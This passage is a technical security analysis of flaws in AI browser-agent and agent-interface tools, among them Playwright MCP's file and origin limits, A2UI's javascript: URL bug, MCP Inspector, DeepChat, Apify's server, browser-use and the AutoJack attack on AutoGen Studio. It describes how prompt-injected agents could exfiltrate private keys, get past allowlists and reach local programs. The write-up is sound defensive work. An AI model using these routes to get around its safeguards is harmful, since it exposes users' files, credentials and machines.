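In a January 2026 release of Playwright MCP, a server that lets AI agents control a browser, Microsoft blocked navigation to file URLs and limited which files an agent could upload. OpenClaw's developers blocked file URLs in their navigation check a month later. Microsoft describes the Playwright MCP limits as protection against accidents. A hijacked agent can get around them because the server also offers a tool that runs code outside the browser.

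### What the server offers

Playwright MCP lets language models use Microsoft's Playwright testing library, so a coding agent such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor can test the site it is building. According to Playwright, the model reads the page's accessibility tree, a text outline of headings, buttons and fields, so it doesn't need screenshots.

The README for Microsoft's *Playwright MCP* lists its tools. `browser_navigate` opens a URL, and `browser_tabs` can open one in a new tab. `browser_file_upload` takes the paths of files on the computer and gives the files to a page that has asked for an upload. `browser_drop` drops files onto a page as if someone had dragged them there. The two script tools are `browser_evaluate`, which runs a script in the page, and `browser_run_code_unsafe`, which runs code in the server itself.

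By default, the browser keeps cookies and logins between sessions in a separate profile for each project. An option gives every session a fresh profile instead. A browser extension can also connect the agent to tabs in the developer's everyday browser.

### The January rules and the March change

Version 0.0.55 introduced the limits. Microsoft's release notes, which a tracking site reproduces as NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.55*, describe these defaults:

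- The browser opens only http, https, about and data URLs, so file URLs fail.
- The same four schemes apply to API requests, which Playwright sends itself without loading a page.
- Uploads can use only files inside the workspace, meaning the folders that the client (the program running the model) has named as its working area. If the client names none, the server uses the folder it is running in.

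The option `--allow-unrestricted-file-access` lifts both the block on file URLs and the limit on uploads.

Which files the agent can upload depends on how the server starts. If it starts in a project folder, the fallback limits uploads to files in that project. If a desktop program starts it in the user's home folder and names no workspace, the agent can upload almost any file the user owns.

Playwright MCP checked URLs against a scheme allowlist, so it also refused view-source URLs. Its rule was slightly looser than OpenClaw's, which rejects data URLs and every `about` page except `about:blank`.

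About two months later, Microsoft replaced the allowlist with a blocklist in release 0.0.69 "for better coverage", according to NewReleases' *npm @playwright/mcp 0.0.69*. The note doesn't list the blocked schemes or explain "better coverage". The developers may have wanted agents to reach pages outside the four allowed schemes. In July, NewReleases' *npm @playwright/mcp 0.0.78* listed a fix for a crash when navigation closed the last tab, giving privileged pages like `chrome://` as an example. The January allowlist would have blocked such an address.

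The README still describes file URLs as blocked, and the September release notes, in NewReleases' *npm @playwright/mcp 0.0.80*, list no further change to the rule. But an operator who relies on the blocklist should test the installed version with a view-source URL that points to a harmless file, because Perplexity's first patch for Comet didn't cover view-source URLs.

### What a data URL allows

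A model can use a data URL to write a small page and view it without saving a file. The page's origin matches no site, so its script can't read the user's inbox or open a file on disk, even if hostile text led the model to open the page.

The document can still do what any untrusted page can, such as show the model further instructions, run its own script and send requests to outside servers. If the agent can visit any site, an attacker gains little from this, because an ordinary https page would work as well. It matters more when the operator has limited the agent to a few sites. A data URL has no host to check against the list of allowed sites, so an attacker who controls none of them could still get the agent to load their own page. The list can still block requests from that page to other sites, because those requests have hosts.

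### Why the upload rule belongs with the URL rule

When a person uploads a file, the browser opens a file picker, and the page receives only the files the person picks. With an upload tool, the model supplies the path, so the picker no longer limits which files the page can receive.

Microsoft's restrictions on file URLs and uploads are both needed, because a hijacked agent could use either route to steal a private key. It could upload the key to an attacker's form without reading it, or open the key as a page and copy the text into a web address, as Comet did with the dummy passwords. Other tools that take file paths need the same check. Release 0.0.69 also fixed the path check in `browser_set_storage_state`, an optional tool that loads saved cookies from a file.

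The rule still allows uploads from inside the workspace because developers need them to test upload forms. It therefore doesn't protect the unpublished source code and database passwords that project folders often contain.

Letting the agent open a project's `index.html` in its own browser would carry a risk, though it seems odd to forbid this when the agent may upload the same file to any website. *Restrictions on File Urls* explains that Chromium bans pages from opening file URLs only if they are not local files themselves. Once the agent has one local page open, a link on it can therefore lead to other files on the disk. An exception for the workspace would need a check after every click, like the one OpenClaw's developers had to add.

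### One option for two permissions

A developer who turns on `--allow-unrestricted-file-access` so the agent can look at a local page also lets it upload any file the developer's account can read, and may do so without thinking about uploads. Someone who only wants to upload a photo from another folder has to allow every file URL too.

Separate options for uploads and file URLs would make the choice clearer but would do little against a hijacked agent, since either permission is enough to leak a file. Limits by folder would help more. For uploads, a client can already add another folder to the workspace and leave the existing option off. Playwright MCP documents nothing similar for file URLs, so a developer has to choose between allowing no local pages and allowing all of them.

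### Allowed and blocked origins

Two other options, `--allowed-origins` and `--blocked-origins`, limit which servers the browser may contact. By default it may contact any server. The blocked list takes precedence, so Playwright MCP blocks an origin that appears on both lists. An operator who supplies only a blocked list leaves every other origin open.

An entry can name an exact origin, such as `https://example.com:8080`, or use an asterisk to allow any port, as in `http://localhost:*`. The exact form is safer for an agent that tests a local website, because it keeps the agent's browser away from programs on the machine's other ports. OpenClaw's hostname entries don't distinguish between ports.

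Playwright's *Configuration* describes the origin lists and the file limits as "convenience defenses to catch unintended access, not a security boundary", and warns that they don't affect redirects. Many sites forward visitors to an address given in the URL, for example after a login. If an allowed site does this without checking the address, a hijacked agent can use it to reach a server that isn't on the list and send data in the address. OpenClaw's interception also misses redirects, but OpenClaw then checks where the tab ended up. Playwright's documentation describes no such check.

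There are at least two more gaps. A developer who built a wrapper around the server for a chat application explains in Glama's *playwright-mcp-guarded* that the lists don't cover traffic from service workers or WebSockets (lasting two-way connections between a page and a server). The option `--block-service-workers` closes the first gap, but no option closes the second. The lists do stop ordinary navigation. When the developer tried a site that wasn't on the allowed list, the browser blocked it.

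An older Playwright documentation page, *Networking and Security*, said never to browse untrusted web content with Playwright MCP, because such content could escape the browser and run code on the machine. The current documentation tells operators to rely on the client's permissions for real isolation.

### The script tools are always on

Both script tools are on by default, and no server setting turns them off. Playwright's *Capabilities* lists them in the core group, which is "always available, cannot be disabled". Operators can add other groups of tools.

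With `browser_evaluate`, a hijacked agent can use any account the developer has logged in to from the agent's browser profile, as in Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome.

The other tool, `browser_run_code_unsafe`, is more dangerous. Playwright's *Code Execution* warns that it runs JavaScript in the server process and is "RCE-equivalent". RCE, or remote code execution, means that an attacker can run code on somebody else's computer. A hijacked agent could use this tool to read a private key without a file URL or an upload, then send it out without going through the origin lists. The January rules can't contain a hijacked agent that has this tool, but they can still stop an agent that hasn't been hijacked from accidentally accessing the wrong folder.

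Microsoft added "unsafe" to the tool's name around May 2026, "to make the sandbox-escape implication explicit", according to NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.72*. Playwright's introduction also advises people to enable the tool only for trusted clients. This advice is confusing because the server always enables the tool. A trusted client can also be running a model that has just read a hostile page.

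An operator therefore has to disable the tool elsewhere. *Playwright MCP Guide* (2026) shows how to do this with Codex's `disabled_tools` setting. The wrapper hides the tool from the model and refuses any call to it. Either method stops the agent from running scripts through that tool, as long as the agent can't edit the settings. To match PinchTab's default, the operator would also have to remove `browser_evaluate`, which the wrapper keeps and uses to extract page text. Mintlify's *Security Considerations*, a copy of the project's documentation, recommends running the server in a container, which limits the files that code in the server can reach.

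A client can also ask the user to approve each call, but the request may be misleading. For several tools, the model writes a description of the page element, which is "used to obtain permission to interact with the element". A hijacked model could describe a "Share" button as one that closes a notice.

The page can also register its own tools through an experimental interface called WebMCP, and the server offers them to the model unless the operator adds `--no-webmcp`. The tools' names and descriptions come from the page, and Playwright warns developers to treat both as untrusted.

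### What the block costs developers

People who build web pages often open them straight from the disk, but several agent tools no longer allow this. Users have complained about other tools as well as Playwright MCP. In November 2025, two months before Playwright MCP version 0.0.55, a user of the Cursor code editor reported in *Browser tool doesn't support file:// URLs* that Cursor's own browser tool would not open local files. The user was writing single-file pages and saw no need to run a server. Others agreed, and one called opening a local file "an essential browser function".

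Cursor's staff suggested using a local web server. They later marked the problem as resolved because users could now right-click a file and open it in a browser, but the agent still couldn't open the file to check its own work. In April 2026, another user reported in *Opening local file in cursor built-in browser* that the built-in browser couldn't preview wireframes (rough page layouts).

A complaint on Google's developer forum, *Can't open local HTML files in browser (worked in v1.18.4)*, may be more closely connected to Microsoft's change. After an update, the user could no longer open local files and got the message "access to file URL is blocked". Adding file URLs to the product's own allowlist did not help. The message resembles Playwright's, but the user doesn't name Playwright as the cause.

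One developer published a package to get around the block. Socket's *playwright-deblock* quotes an error message with the same four schemes as version 0.0.55 and describes a fix that takes one line of code. When a Playwright script tries to open a file URL, the package starts a web server on the same machine, serves the file's whole folder and opens the page from that server. As a fallback, it packs the page with its images and styles into a data URL.

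ClawHub's *Static Server*, an add-on for OpenClaw, includes instructions for starting a local server when an agent's browser tools block file URLs. If the agent names a single file, the add-on serves the folder that contains it. An agent with a terminal could do the same without the add-on, so blocking file URLs is weak protection if the agent can also start programs.

### Serving the files from a local web server

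A local server makes the file available at an http address, which the scheme rule accepts. The risk depends mostly on which folder the developer serves and who can connect to the server.

| Way to preview a page | Local files the agent can open | Who else gains access | What the page's script can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| File URL, with the unrestricted option on | Every file the user's account can read | Nobody | Normally no other file, in Chromium |
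| Local server | The served folder and everything below it | Other programs on the machine, and other machines if the server accepts their connections | Every file the server offers |
| Data URL | None, apart from what the URL contains | Nobody | Only its own document |

Starting the server in a small folder gives the agent much less access than the unrestricted option and keeps the limit on uploads. The advantage disappears if the developer starts the server at the top of the home folder. The server lets the browser open local files by path only if they are below the folder where the server started, although one person on the Cursor forum wrote that it allows "any local file".

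However, loading a page through a local server gives its script more access than opening the page from disk. In Chromium, a page opened from disk can't read other files in its folder, but pages from one local server share an origin, so a script in any of them can fetch the others. If someone has downloaded a malicious page into the project folder, opening it through the server lets its script read the source code and any password file available through the server.

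Python's built-in server, which Cursor's staff recommended, accepts connections from other machines by default, so a stranger on a shared network could also browse the folder if no firewall blocks them. The same-origin policy normally stops other websites from reading the folder through the developer's browser, but DNS rebinding can get around this. Playwright MCP's own server was vulnerable to DNS rebinding before version 0.0.40, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026).

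A developer can avoid most of this by copying the finished page into its own folder, serving only that folder at 127.0.0.1, and stopping the server afterwards. If the agent needs no other site, the allowed list can contain just that address and port.

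## A2UI: agent-supplied links that run scripts in the host application

An agent can run a script in a user's browser without a browser tool. Many applications show an agent's replies in a web page, including its links and buttons. If the application opens their addresses without checking them, a javascript URL will run in the application's own page. A2UI, a Google format meant to keep agents from sending code, had this flaw in its shared web library.

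### How an agent describes an interface

With A2UI (Agent-to-User Interface), an agent that books restaurant tables can show a form with a date picker instead of asking for the date in a chat message. The agent sends a description of the form as JSON, and a program in the application, called the renderer, draws the form from the application's own components. The agent may belong to someone other than the application's owner. In one of A2UI's listed uses, a main agent passes a task to a remote travel-booking agent and shows the returned interface in the chat window.

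The application keeps a catalog of the components and functions that an agent may use. A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025) describes a ready-made Basic Catalog of 18 components, such as text, images and buttons, and 15 functions. A button can either report a click to the agent or call one of the functions. This one opens a restaurant's menu:

```
{
  "id": "menu_button",
  "component": "Button",
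  "child": "menu_label",
  "action": {
    "functionCall": {
      "@call": "openUrl",
      "args": {"url": "https://restaurant.example/menu"}
    }
  }
}
```

Google's *Introducing A2UI* presents the format as a security measure because running model-written code may be dangerous, whereas A2UI is "a declarative data format, not executable code". Google Cloud goes further, promising that a remote agent "can't inject arbitrary code or steal credentials through a UI widget".

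The catalog does limit which functions an agent can call. But the agent also chooses the arguments, and a URL can contain code.

### The unchecked URL

NVD's *CVE-2026-10032 Detail* (August 4, 2026) reports that the `openUrl` function passed the agent's URL to the browser's `window.open` function without checking the URL's scheme. Given a `javascript:` URL, `window.open` creates a blank window with the origin of the page that opened it and runs the script there, so the script has the application's access.

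The function was in `web_core`, the package A2UI describes as the common base of its Lit, Angular and React renderers, so the missing check affected applications built with any of the three. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-10032* (2026) lists every version from 0.9.0 to 0.10.1 as affected.

The danger of javascript URLs was well known. Google's Flutter team helped develop A2UI, and Flutter's library for opening links on the web already blocked javascript URLs, as Flutter's *[url_launcher_web] Disallows launching "javascript:" URLs. (#5180)* shows.

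NVD describes the attacker as a malicious agent, which fits a remote agent run by a stranger. A prompt injection could also make an honest agent add the same button.

A script in an A2UI link runs in the application that hosts the agent, whereas in Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome it ran in whatever site the agent had open. The attacker reaches only one origin, but it is often a valuable one, because the page may contain the whole conversation, data that the agent has fetched from the user's other accounts, and the buttons for approving the agent's actions. The script could type a new request in the user's name and then approve the resulting actions.

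A separate browser profile for the agent would have limited the damage in Zenity's attack, but it doesn't help here because the script runs in the browser where the user is talking to the agent.

### What the user agrees to by clicking

The attack works only if the user clicks the button. In version 1.0 of the format, the agent can't call `openUrl` remotely, and the renderer must refuse to run it unless the user has just taken an action such as clicking. These rules stop an agent from opening windows by itself.

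Users can't tell from an A2UI button what clicking it will do. The agent writes the button's label in one component and the URL in another, so a button marked "View menu" can open any URL. Browsers usually show the destination when the pointer rests on an ordinary link, but not when it rests on a button that calls a function.

The URL can also change after the button appears. The agent can set the button to read its URL from an entry in the interface's data, which A2UI lets the agent update at any time. A person or program that inspected the button when it arrived may therefore have approved a different URL from the one the button later uses.

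Claude handles links from embedded apps more carefully. According to Anthropic, it shows the user the full address and waits for confirmation before opening a link. Developers can register destinations that skip this step, but only when the request follows a real click. The confirmation helps most when the address is short and the user knows which site to expect.

### Default exposure and the score of 6.1

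The Basic Catalog is on by default, so applications were exposed without any special configuration. Most finished A2UI products are expected to define their own catalog, and one without `openUrl` would have avoided the flaw. However, version 1.0 lets an agent combine several catalogs in one interface and name the catalog that each function comes from. `openUrl` therefore remains available if a developer adds a custom catalog without removing the Basic Catalog.

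NVD's record describes the flaw as having "Critical severity" but lists a score from Google of 6.1 out of 10, which is medium. Google rated the possible loss of confidentiality and integrity as high, but the score includes a reduction because nobody had reported an attack. Without that reduction, the score would be in the high range (7.0 to 8.9), still below the 9.0 needed for critical.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-10032* (2026) also lists a score of 6.1, but under the older version 3.1 of the scoring system. The match is a coincidence, since this score is based on a low impact and an attacker with no privileges, while Google assumed a high impact and some privileges. The low impact is hard to reconcile with a script that has the page's full access. The same record includes another assessment, with a technical impact of "total" and no known exploitation.

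In September, *CVE-2026-10032* (2026), from the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre NCSC-NL, gave an exploit prediction score of 0.00197, or about a 0.2% chance of attacks within 30 days. The score is useful for deciding which patches to install first, but it is little help in judging the harm to a particular application, which depends on what its page can do. An attack would do little harm to a demonstration that shows restaurant menus, but a company's internal assistant may have access to customer records.

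### The fix and where it has to run

According to SentinelOne's AI-generated entry, *CVE-2026-10032*, the fix makes `openUrl` check the URL's scheme and pass only http and https URLs to `window.open`. Neither SentinelOne nor NVD names the first fixed version. Developers should install a version later than 0.10.1 and confirm that clicking a button with a harmless javascript URL does nothing. Those who have written a renderer without `web_core` need to add the same check.

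SentinelOne also suggests filtering the agent's messages on the server and gives a sample check that looks for a URL inside the button. This is a weak substitute for a check inside `openUrl`, which runs on the finished URL. On the server, the URL may be elsewhere in the message or arrive in a later one, and A2UI can assemble it from several pieces of data when the user clicks.

The allowlist breaks buttons that start an email or a phone call, because they use the mailto and tel schemes. An application that needs these buttons can offer separate functions that take an email address or phone number instead of a whole URL.

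A permitted https address can still leak data, as it did in the attack on Comet. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses they receive. In A2UI, a hijacked agent could put part of the conversation in the address behind a button or in the address of an image. The browser would normally request the image without a click.

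### MCP Inspector: from a script to the developer's computer

Eleven months earlier, a similar flaw in MCP Inspector had more serious consequences. Developers run this program on their own computers to test MCP servers. NVD's *CVE-2025-58444 Detail* describes the flaw as cross-site scripting through a malicious redirect address.

The project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G9HG-QHMF-Q45M* (2025), describes the attack. When a developer connected the Inspector to a remote server, the server replied with an address for the Inspector to open. A hostile server could send a crafted address that ran a script in the Inspector's page. The script could then use the Inspector's built-in proxy, a helper program outside the browser, to run commands on the developer's computer.

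OSV's *GHSA-g9hg-qhmf-q45m* (2025) rates the Inspector flaw 8.6 (high). Both products accepted an address from a party they had no reason to trust. The Inspector's page could also send commands to a program with the developer's own access to the machine, so the script was not confined to the browser. An application built with A2UI would have the same problem if its page could start local programs.

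Version 0.16.6 of the Inspector validates these addresses and prevents the script from running. The advisory warns about untrusted servers, but testing unfamiliar servers is a normal use for such a tool.

### DeepChat: links that go to the operating system

A link in a desktop application can start another program without running any script. DeepChat is a desktop client for AI models and agents, built with Electron, which packages a web page and a browser engine as a desktop application. When the user clicks a link, DeepChat can pass the URL to Electron's `shell.openExternal` function. The operating system then chooses a program based on the URL's scheme. An https URL opens in the browser, while other schemes may open a mail program, a file search or any installed application that has registered its own scheme.

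Each of those programs receives input from whoever wrote the link, and some were not designed for hostile input. A browser often prompts the user before starting another program, but an Electron application that calls `shell.openExternal` has to supply its own check.

DeepChat's developers merged a URL-scheme allowlist on February 14, 2026, according to SecureLayer7. The allowlist was in the script that connects the page to the rest of the application. MITRE's *CVE-2026-43899* (2026) describes a second route that the allowlist didn't cover. If a link in a model's reply was set to open in a new window, a different part of DeepChat handled it and passed the URL directly to `shell.openExternal`.

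A compromised model service could supply such a link in its reply, as could an attacker. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-43899* (2026) gives the flaw a critical score of 9.6, and its title lists remote code execution as the result. The score is for an attack that requires the user to do something, such as click the link.

As with PinchTab's wait command, DeepChat's check was on one route instead of at the call to `shell.openExternal`, which every route passes through. Version 1.0.4-beta.1 fixed this. It also fixed a flaw described in OSV's *CVE-2026-43900*, where DeepChat filtered a link before decoding it, which let an encoded javascript link through.

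Desktop applications sometimes have good reasons to open other programs, so allowing only `http` and `https` may be too strict. One compromise is Anthropic's rule for Claude's embedded apps, which lets a developer register a custom scheme to skip the confirmation prompt only if the developer's own application owns that scheme. Anthropic rejects general schemes such as `file`, `javascript` and `mailto`, along with Windows schemes such as `search-ms` and `shell`.

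### What a content security policy would have stopped

A website sends a content security policy with a page to tell the browser which scripts and other resources the page may use. A strict policy lists the approved sources of scripts and forbids inline scripts, which are written directly into the page. Browsers treat a javascript URL as an inline script, so a strict policy on the host application would have blocked the script in the A2UI attack, even with the faulty version of `openUrl`.

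Many applications don't have such a policy. Older code often depends on inline scripts, so developers add the exception `unsafe-inline`, which normally allows javascript URLs too. Some sites use a report-only mode, in which the browser records violations but still runs the script. SentinelOne recommends a policy without `unsafe-inline` as a temporary measure for applications that can't yet install the fix.

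| What the agent supplies | Effect of a strict policy |
|---|---|
| A button with a javascript URL | The browser refuses to run the script |
| A button with an https URL that contains private text | None; the page opens and its server receives the text |
| An image whose address contains private text | The browser blocks it only if the policy also restricts where images may come from |
| A link that a desktop application passes to the operating system | None, because the policy covers what the page loads and runs, not what the application does with a URL |

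By the same reasoning, a policy would not have stopped DeepChat from passing links to other programs. In MCP Inspector, it would have blocked the crafted address's code before it could contact the proxy if that code ran as an inline script, but the advisory doesn't say exactly how the code ran.

A website also can't rely on its content security policy to stop scripts run by an agent's browser tool. A script sent through the CDP command `Runtime.evaluate` comes from the program controlling the browser, so the page's ban on inline scripts doesn't apply to it. A strict policy protects a webmail provider against `javascript:` links in its own pages, but not against a hijacked agent that can run scripts through its browser tool.

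## AutoGen Studio and similar tools: web addresses that reach the local machine

In June 2026, Microsoft researchers described an attack they named AutoJack, in which an AI agent opened a web page and the page then started a program on the developer's computer. The agent needed no script tool. A scheme allowlist would have accepted the address the agent opened, because it began with http and such a list does not check where an address leads.

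### Loopback, private and metadata addresses

A hostname such as `shop.example` stands for an IP address, which determines where a request goes. A public IP address leads to the same place from anywhere on the internet, but where other addresses lead depends on where the request starts. MDN's *Local network access* divides these into loopback addresses, which lead back to the same device, and local (or private) addresses, which work only on the device's own network. Cloud providers add a special address for the servers they rent out.

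| Kind | Examples | What answers there |
|---|---|---|
| Loopback | `localhost`, `::1`, `127.0.0.1` and every other address that starts with 127 | Programs on the same machine, such as a test website, a database or a developer tool |
| Private | Addresses that start with 10, with 192.168, or with 172.16 to 172.31 | Routers, printers and a company's internal sites |
| Cloud metadata | Usually `169.254.169.254` | A service that tells a rented server about itself and often gives it credentials |

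The metadata address matters mainly for agents that run on rented servers. On a laptop, there is usually nothing there.

Other machines can't connect to a program that accepts only loopback connections, so its developers often leave out a login. They assume that anyone who can connect is already using the computer. But the browser is on the computer too, and it runs code from every site the user visits. When a page's script sends a request to `localhost`, the request comes from the same machine as the owner's requests.

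The same-origin policy normally stops the script from reading the reply, but it doesn't cover WebSockets, which many developer tools use. For those, the browser sends the page's origin in an Origin header, and the server has to reject origins that aren't allowed. An agent can also open the local address directly as a page, without using a script.

### A check that covered only the scheme

Apify runs web scrapers for its customers and offers an MCP server through which agents can use them. One of the server's tools, `get-html-skeleton`, took a URL from the caller, opened it in a browser and returned the document. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026), the tool checked that the URL was well formed and began with http or https, but did not check the hostname or the IP address it resolved to.

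Any caller could therefore request a loopback, private or metadata address and read the result, including a server's cloud credentials. OSV lists the flaw's severity as 8.7 out of 10 (high), with no privileges needed to exploit it. When the caller is an agent, the URL can come from a hostile page the agent has just read.

The `isValidHttpUrl` function checked that an address was a valid web address, and the tool wrongly treated any valid address as safe. A rule against private addresses, like OpenClaw's, would have blocked these requests. Apify instead removed the tool in version 0.9.12.

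### One URL, two hostnames

A check on a URL's destination can still fail. browser-use, an open-source Python library for building browser agents, lets developers set a list of allowed domains. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, examined its code and found that a URL could pass this check and still take the browser to a program on the same machine.

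The flaw involved an old and rarely used feature of URLs. A username and password can come before the hostname, with an @ sign after them. In `https://shop.example:secret@mail.example/`, the host is `mail.example`, and `shop.example` is only a username. browser-use 0.1.44 and the browser handled such an address differently:

```
the part after https://       shop.example:secret@mail.example

browser-use 0.1.44            text before the first colon   ->  shop.example
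the browser                   text after the @ sign         ->  mail.example
```

The library's developers expected a colon only before a port number, so their code cut the text at the first colon and kept what came before it. If `shop.example` was on the list, the code approved the URL, but the browser opened `mail.example`. Comet's first patch had a similar problem with view-source URLs.

The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.45. Other developers can avoid it by getting the hostname from a URL parser instead of splitting the URL string themselves.

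Sources differ widely on the flaw's severity. Mudryi and colleagues scored it 9.3, or critical, because it defeated the library's only security mechanism. *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a score of 4.0, or medium. The flaw did not affect developers who had set no allowlist, since the library already allowed them every URL.

The domain list also helped protect passwords for users who had set one. browser-use can show the model placeholders instead of a user's login details, and the library replaces them with the real values when the agent acts. In another test, Mudryi and colleagues put hostile text in a GitHub issue to make an agent submit its placeholders to their own website. The agent had no domain list, and a working one limited to GitHub would have kept it off that site. The paper reports a fix for the domain check but not for this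 problem.

Apify's server had two more flaws in how it handled URLs. First, a tool for reading Apify's documentation accepted any URL that started with the text of an allowed address. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46341* (2026) explains that an attacker could use a longer hostname that begins the same way, or put the allowed name in the URL's username field. Version 0.9.21 fixed this. Second, the server joined a trusted address to a path supplied by a third party without checking the resulting URL. OSV's *CVE-2026-50143* (2026) reports that this could leak the user's Apify token, and lists version 0.10.11 as the fix. A path can change the hostname if the trusted part doesn't end with a slash, so a check has to examine the finished URL.

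### How AutoJack reached the developer's machine

AutoGen is a Microsoft Research framework for building multi-agent systems, and AutoGen Studio is its prototyping interface. Developers run Studio on their own machines to combine agents and attach tools to them, including MCP servers. Many MCP servers are small programs that the client has to start. The development version of Studio started them through a WebSocket at a local address. A caller could connect to it and name a command, which Studio then ran.

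Microsoft (2026) tested the attack with an agent that summarizes web pages, built with AutoGen and running on the same machine as Studio. The user gave the agent an address, and the agent opened it in a headless browser. The page's script connected to Studio's WebSocket and specified a program, which Studio started under the developer's account. The program was the Windows calculator, but Studio would have run any other command the same way.

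Studio itself launched the calculator, so the attack did not require a flaw in the browser. It depended on three weaknesses in Studio:

| Weakness | What was wrong | What the developers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Studio relied on a list of local origins to keep strangers out | Microsoft reports no change |
| Login | Studio exempted its MCP addresses from the login check, and the WebSocket's own code had no check | MCP addresses now go through the normal login check |
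| Command | Studio took the command from the connection request and ran it | Studio stores the command beforehand under a random one-time identifier and refuses unknown identifiers |

The exemption existed because a general login check can't handle WebSockets in quite the same way as ordinary requests. The design left the check to each WebSocket's own code, but nobody wrote that code for the MCP connection. Turning on one of Studio's three login methods would therefore have protected the ordinary addresses but not this one. With login turned off, Studio now depends on the one-time identifier alone.

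Browsers normally send a page's own origin whether a person or an agent opened the page, so the list of allowed origins should have blocked the hostile page in both cases. Microsoft instead argues that the list would stop a person's browser but not an agent's, because anything a local agent loads "inherits the localhost identity". The list may never have applied to this connection, since Microsoft classifies the weakness as missing origin validation and the WebSocket code in its report contains no origin check. If so, a developer who visited the page in an everyday browser would have been at risk too.

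### Why a script gate would not have helped

The attack would have worked even if a developer had removed every script command from the agent. The agent only had to open a public web address. The browser then ran the page's ordinary script, which connected to the local machine. A check for private addresses in the agent's open command would not have stopped this, because the address the agent opened was public. A short list of allowed sites could have prevented the agent from opening the page. Otherwise, the browser or the network has to block the page's own request.

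The model's resistance to prompt injection also matters less than usual, because injected text is only one way to bring the agent to the page. In Microsoft's test, the user supplied the address. Microsoft acknowledges that Prompt Shields, the filter it sells for injected text, does not intercept the script that runs once the page has loaded.

### Which versions were affected

The vulnerable code reached PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages, only in pre-releases of AutoGen Studio. The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-releases, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the code in both. pepy.tech's *autogenstudio* dates the second to July 23, 2025, almost eleven months before Microsoft's report. Microsoft states that the code never shipped in a PyPI release, which is correct for stable releases. Its researchers searched the current release, 0.4.2.2, and did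 not find the vulnerable connection.

The standard installer fetches a pre-release only if the user asks for one, so an ordinary installation was safe. People were at risk if they had chosen a pre-release or built Studio from its GitHub code before the fix. When The Hacker News published its article, PyPI had no fixed build, so they had to install the corrected code from GitHub. Microsoft reported no attacks outside its own tests.

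Microsoft advises developers not to run Studio on the same machine as an agent that browses untrusted pages. If they must, The Hacker News suggests separate containers or virtual machines. A container normally has its own loopback address, so `localhost` in the agent's browser would not reach Studio. The browser might still reach the host computer at a private address, so it also makes sense to follow Microsoft's advice to have Studio accept only loopback connections, although that setting would not have stopped AutoJack without the separate containers or virtual machines.

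Microsoft also recommends an allowlist of programs that may start as MCP servers. Listing only programs would give limited protection, because many servers start through a general launcher. For example, Playwright's instructions for its MCP server use `npx`, which can download and run any package named in the command. A useful allowlist would have to cover the package as well as the launcher.

### The browser's permission prompt

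Browsers have begun to restrict this kind of request. Since version 142, Chrome has asked the user before letting a public website contact a private or loopback address, according to Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment*. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) announced the same prompt for WebSockets in version 147, which came out in April 2026, two months before Microsoft's report. Microsoft doesn't say which version its agent used or whether the protection was active. According to Visualware, Firefox and Safari did not enforce these restrictions at the time.

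The prompt is less useful for agents than for people. A headless browser has no user watching to answer it, and the operator may have granted permissions in advance, which Playwright MCP has an option to do. The prompt also applies only to certain requests. MDN lists a page's background requests, embedded frames and WebSockets, but not loading the main page of a tab, so an agent that opens a router's address directly would get the router's page without a prompt.

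### DNS rebinding and Playwright MCP

Even where the same-origin policy applies, an attacker may be able to get around it. The policy compares hostnames, not IP addresses, so DNS rebinding can defeat it just as it could defeat OpenClaw's check. The attack has four steps:

1. The victim's browser opens a page from the attacker's domain, whose name stands for the attacker's server.
2. The attacker changes the name to stand for `127.0.0.1`.
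3. The page's script sends a request to its own hostname. The browser looks up the name again and contacts a program on the victim's machine.
4. The scheme, hostname and port are the same as before, so the browser lets the script read the reply.

Playwright MCP can run as a web server on the developer's machine, and before version 0.0.40 an attacker could reach it this way. GitLab explains that a hostile page in the victim's browser could then call the server's tools. The page could have used them to control the agent's browser and any accounts logged in there. It would not have needed prompt injection, because it could send commands without involving the model.

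VulnCheck's *Microsoft Playwright MCP Server &lt; 0.0.40 DNS Rebinding via Missing Origin Header Validation* gives this flaw, CVE-2025-9611, a severity score of 7.2 (high). The score is based on a high impact on availability and a low impact on confidentiality, which is odd for a server that can read logged-in pages.

GitLab and VulnCheck both attribute the flaw to a missing check of the Origin header, but the patch checks the Host header, which contains the hostname that the browser or program used to address the server. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-9611*, the server now compares this name with a list of allowed hosts and refuses the request if the name isn't on it. By default, the list contains only the host the server is running on.

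The two headers catch different attacks, because a page's script can't change either of them:

| Who sends the request to the local server | Host header | Origin header |
|---|---|---|
| An MCP client on the same machine | `localhost` | None |
| A page on a hostile site that contacts `localhost` directly | `localhost` | The hostile site |
| A page on a hostile site after DNS rebinding | The hostile site | The hostile site, or none on some requests |

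A server that checks only the `Host` header would miss a page that contacts `localhost` directly. Some requests after DNS rebinding could get past a check of `Origin` alone, because servers have to accept requests without that header. The documentation for the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript library notes that clients other than browsers don't send `Origin`, and it recommends checking both headers.

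Many other servers had the same gap as Playwright MCP. The protocol's security warning tells developers to check the Origin header, but several of its official libraries did not protect servers by default. Mondoo's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f* describes the problem in the Python library, and its *GHSA-xw59-hvm2-8pj6* describes it in the Go library. Both concern servers that run without a login. The Rust library did not check Host before version 1.4.0, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-42559*, and the Ruby library checked neither header before version 0.23.0, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-63118*. All four libraries now have protection, but a server built with an older version keeps the flaw until its developers update it. Some servers leave the choice to the operator. The one described in Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* gained a Host check in version 0.25.0 but still accepts every host by default, with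 a warning at startup.

Neither header proves who sent a request, because another program on the machine can set both to any value. The TypeScript library's ready-made Origin check also accepts pages from any port on `localhost`, so a malicious page that a developer previews through a local web server would pass both checks. Only the same-origin policy would then protect the tools from that page. A server can block such pages and untrusted programs by requiring a secret token with every request, as PinchTab does, provided that they can't read the token.

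## Research proposals for confining browser agents outside the model

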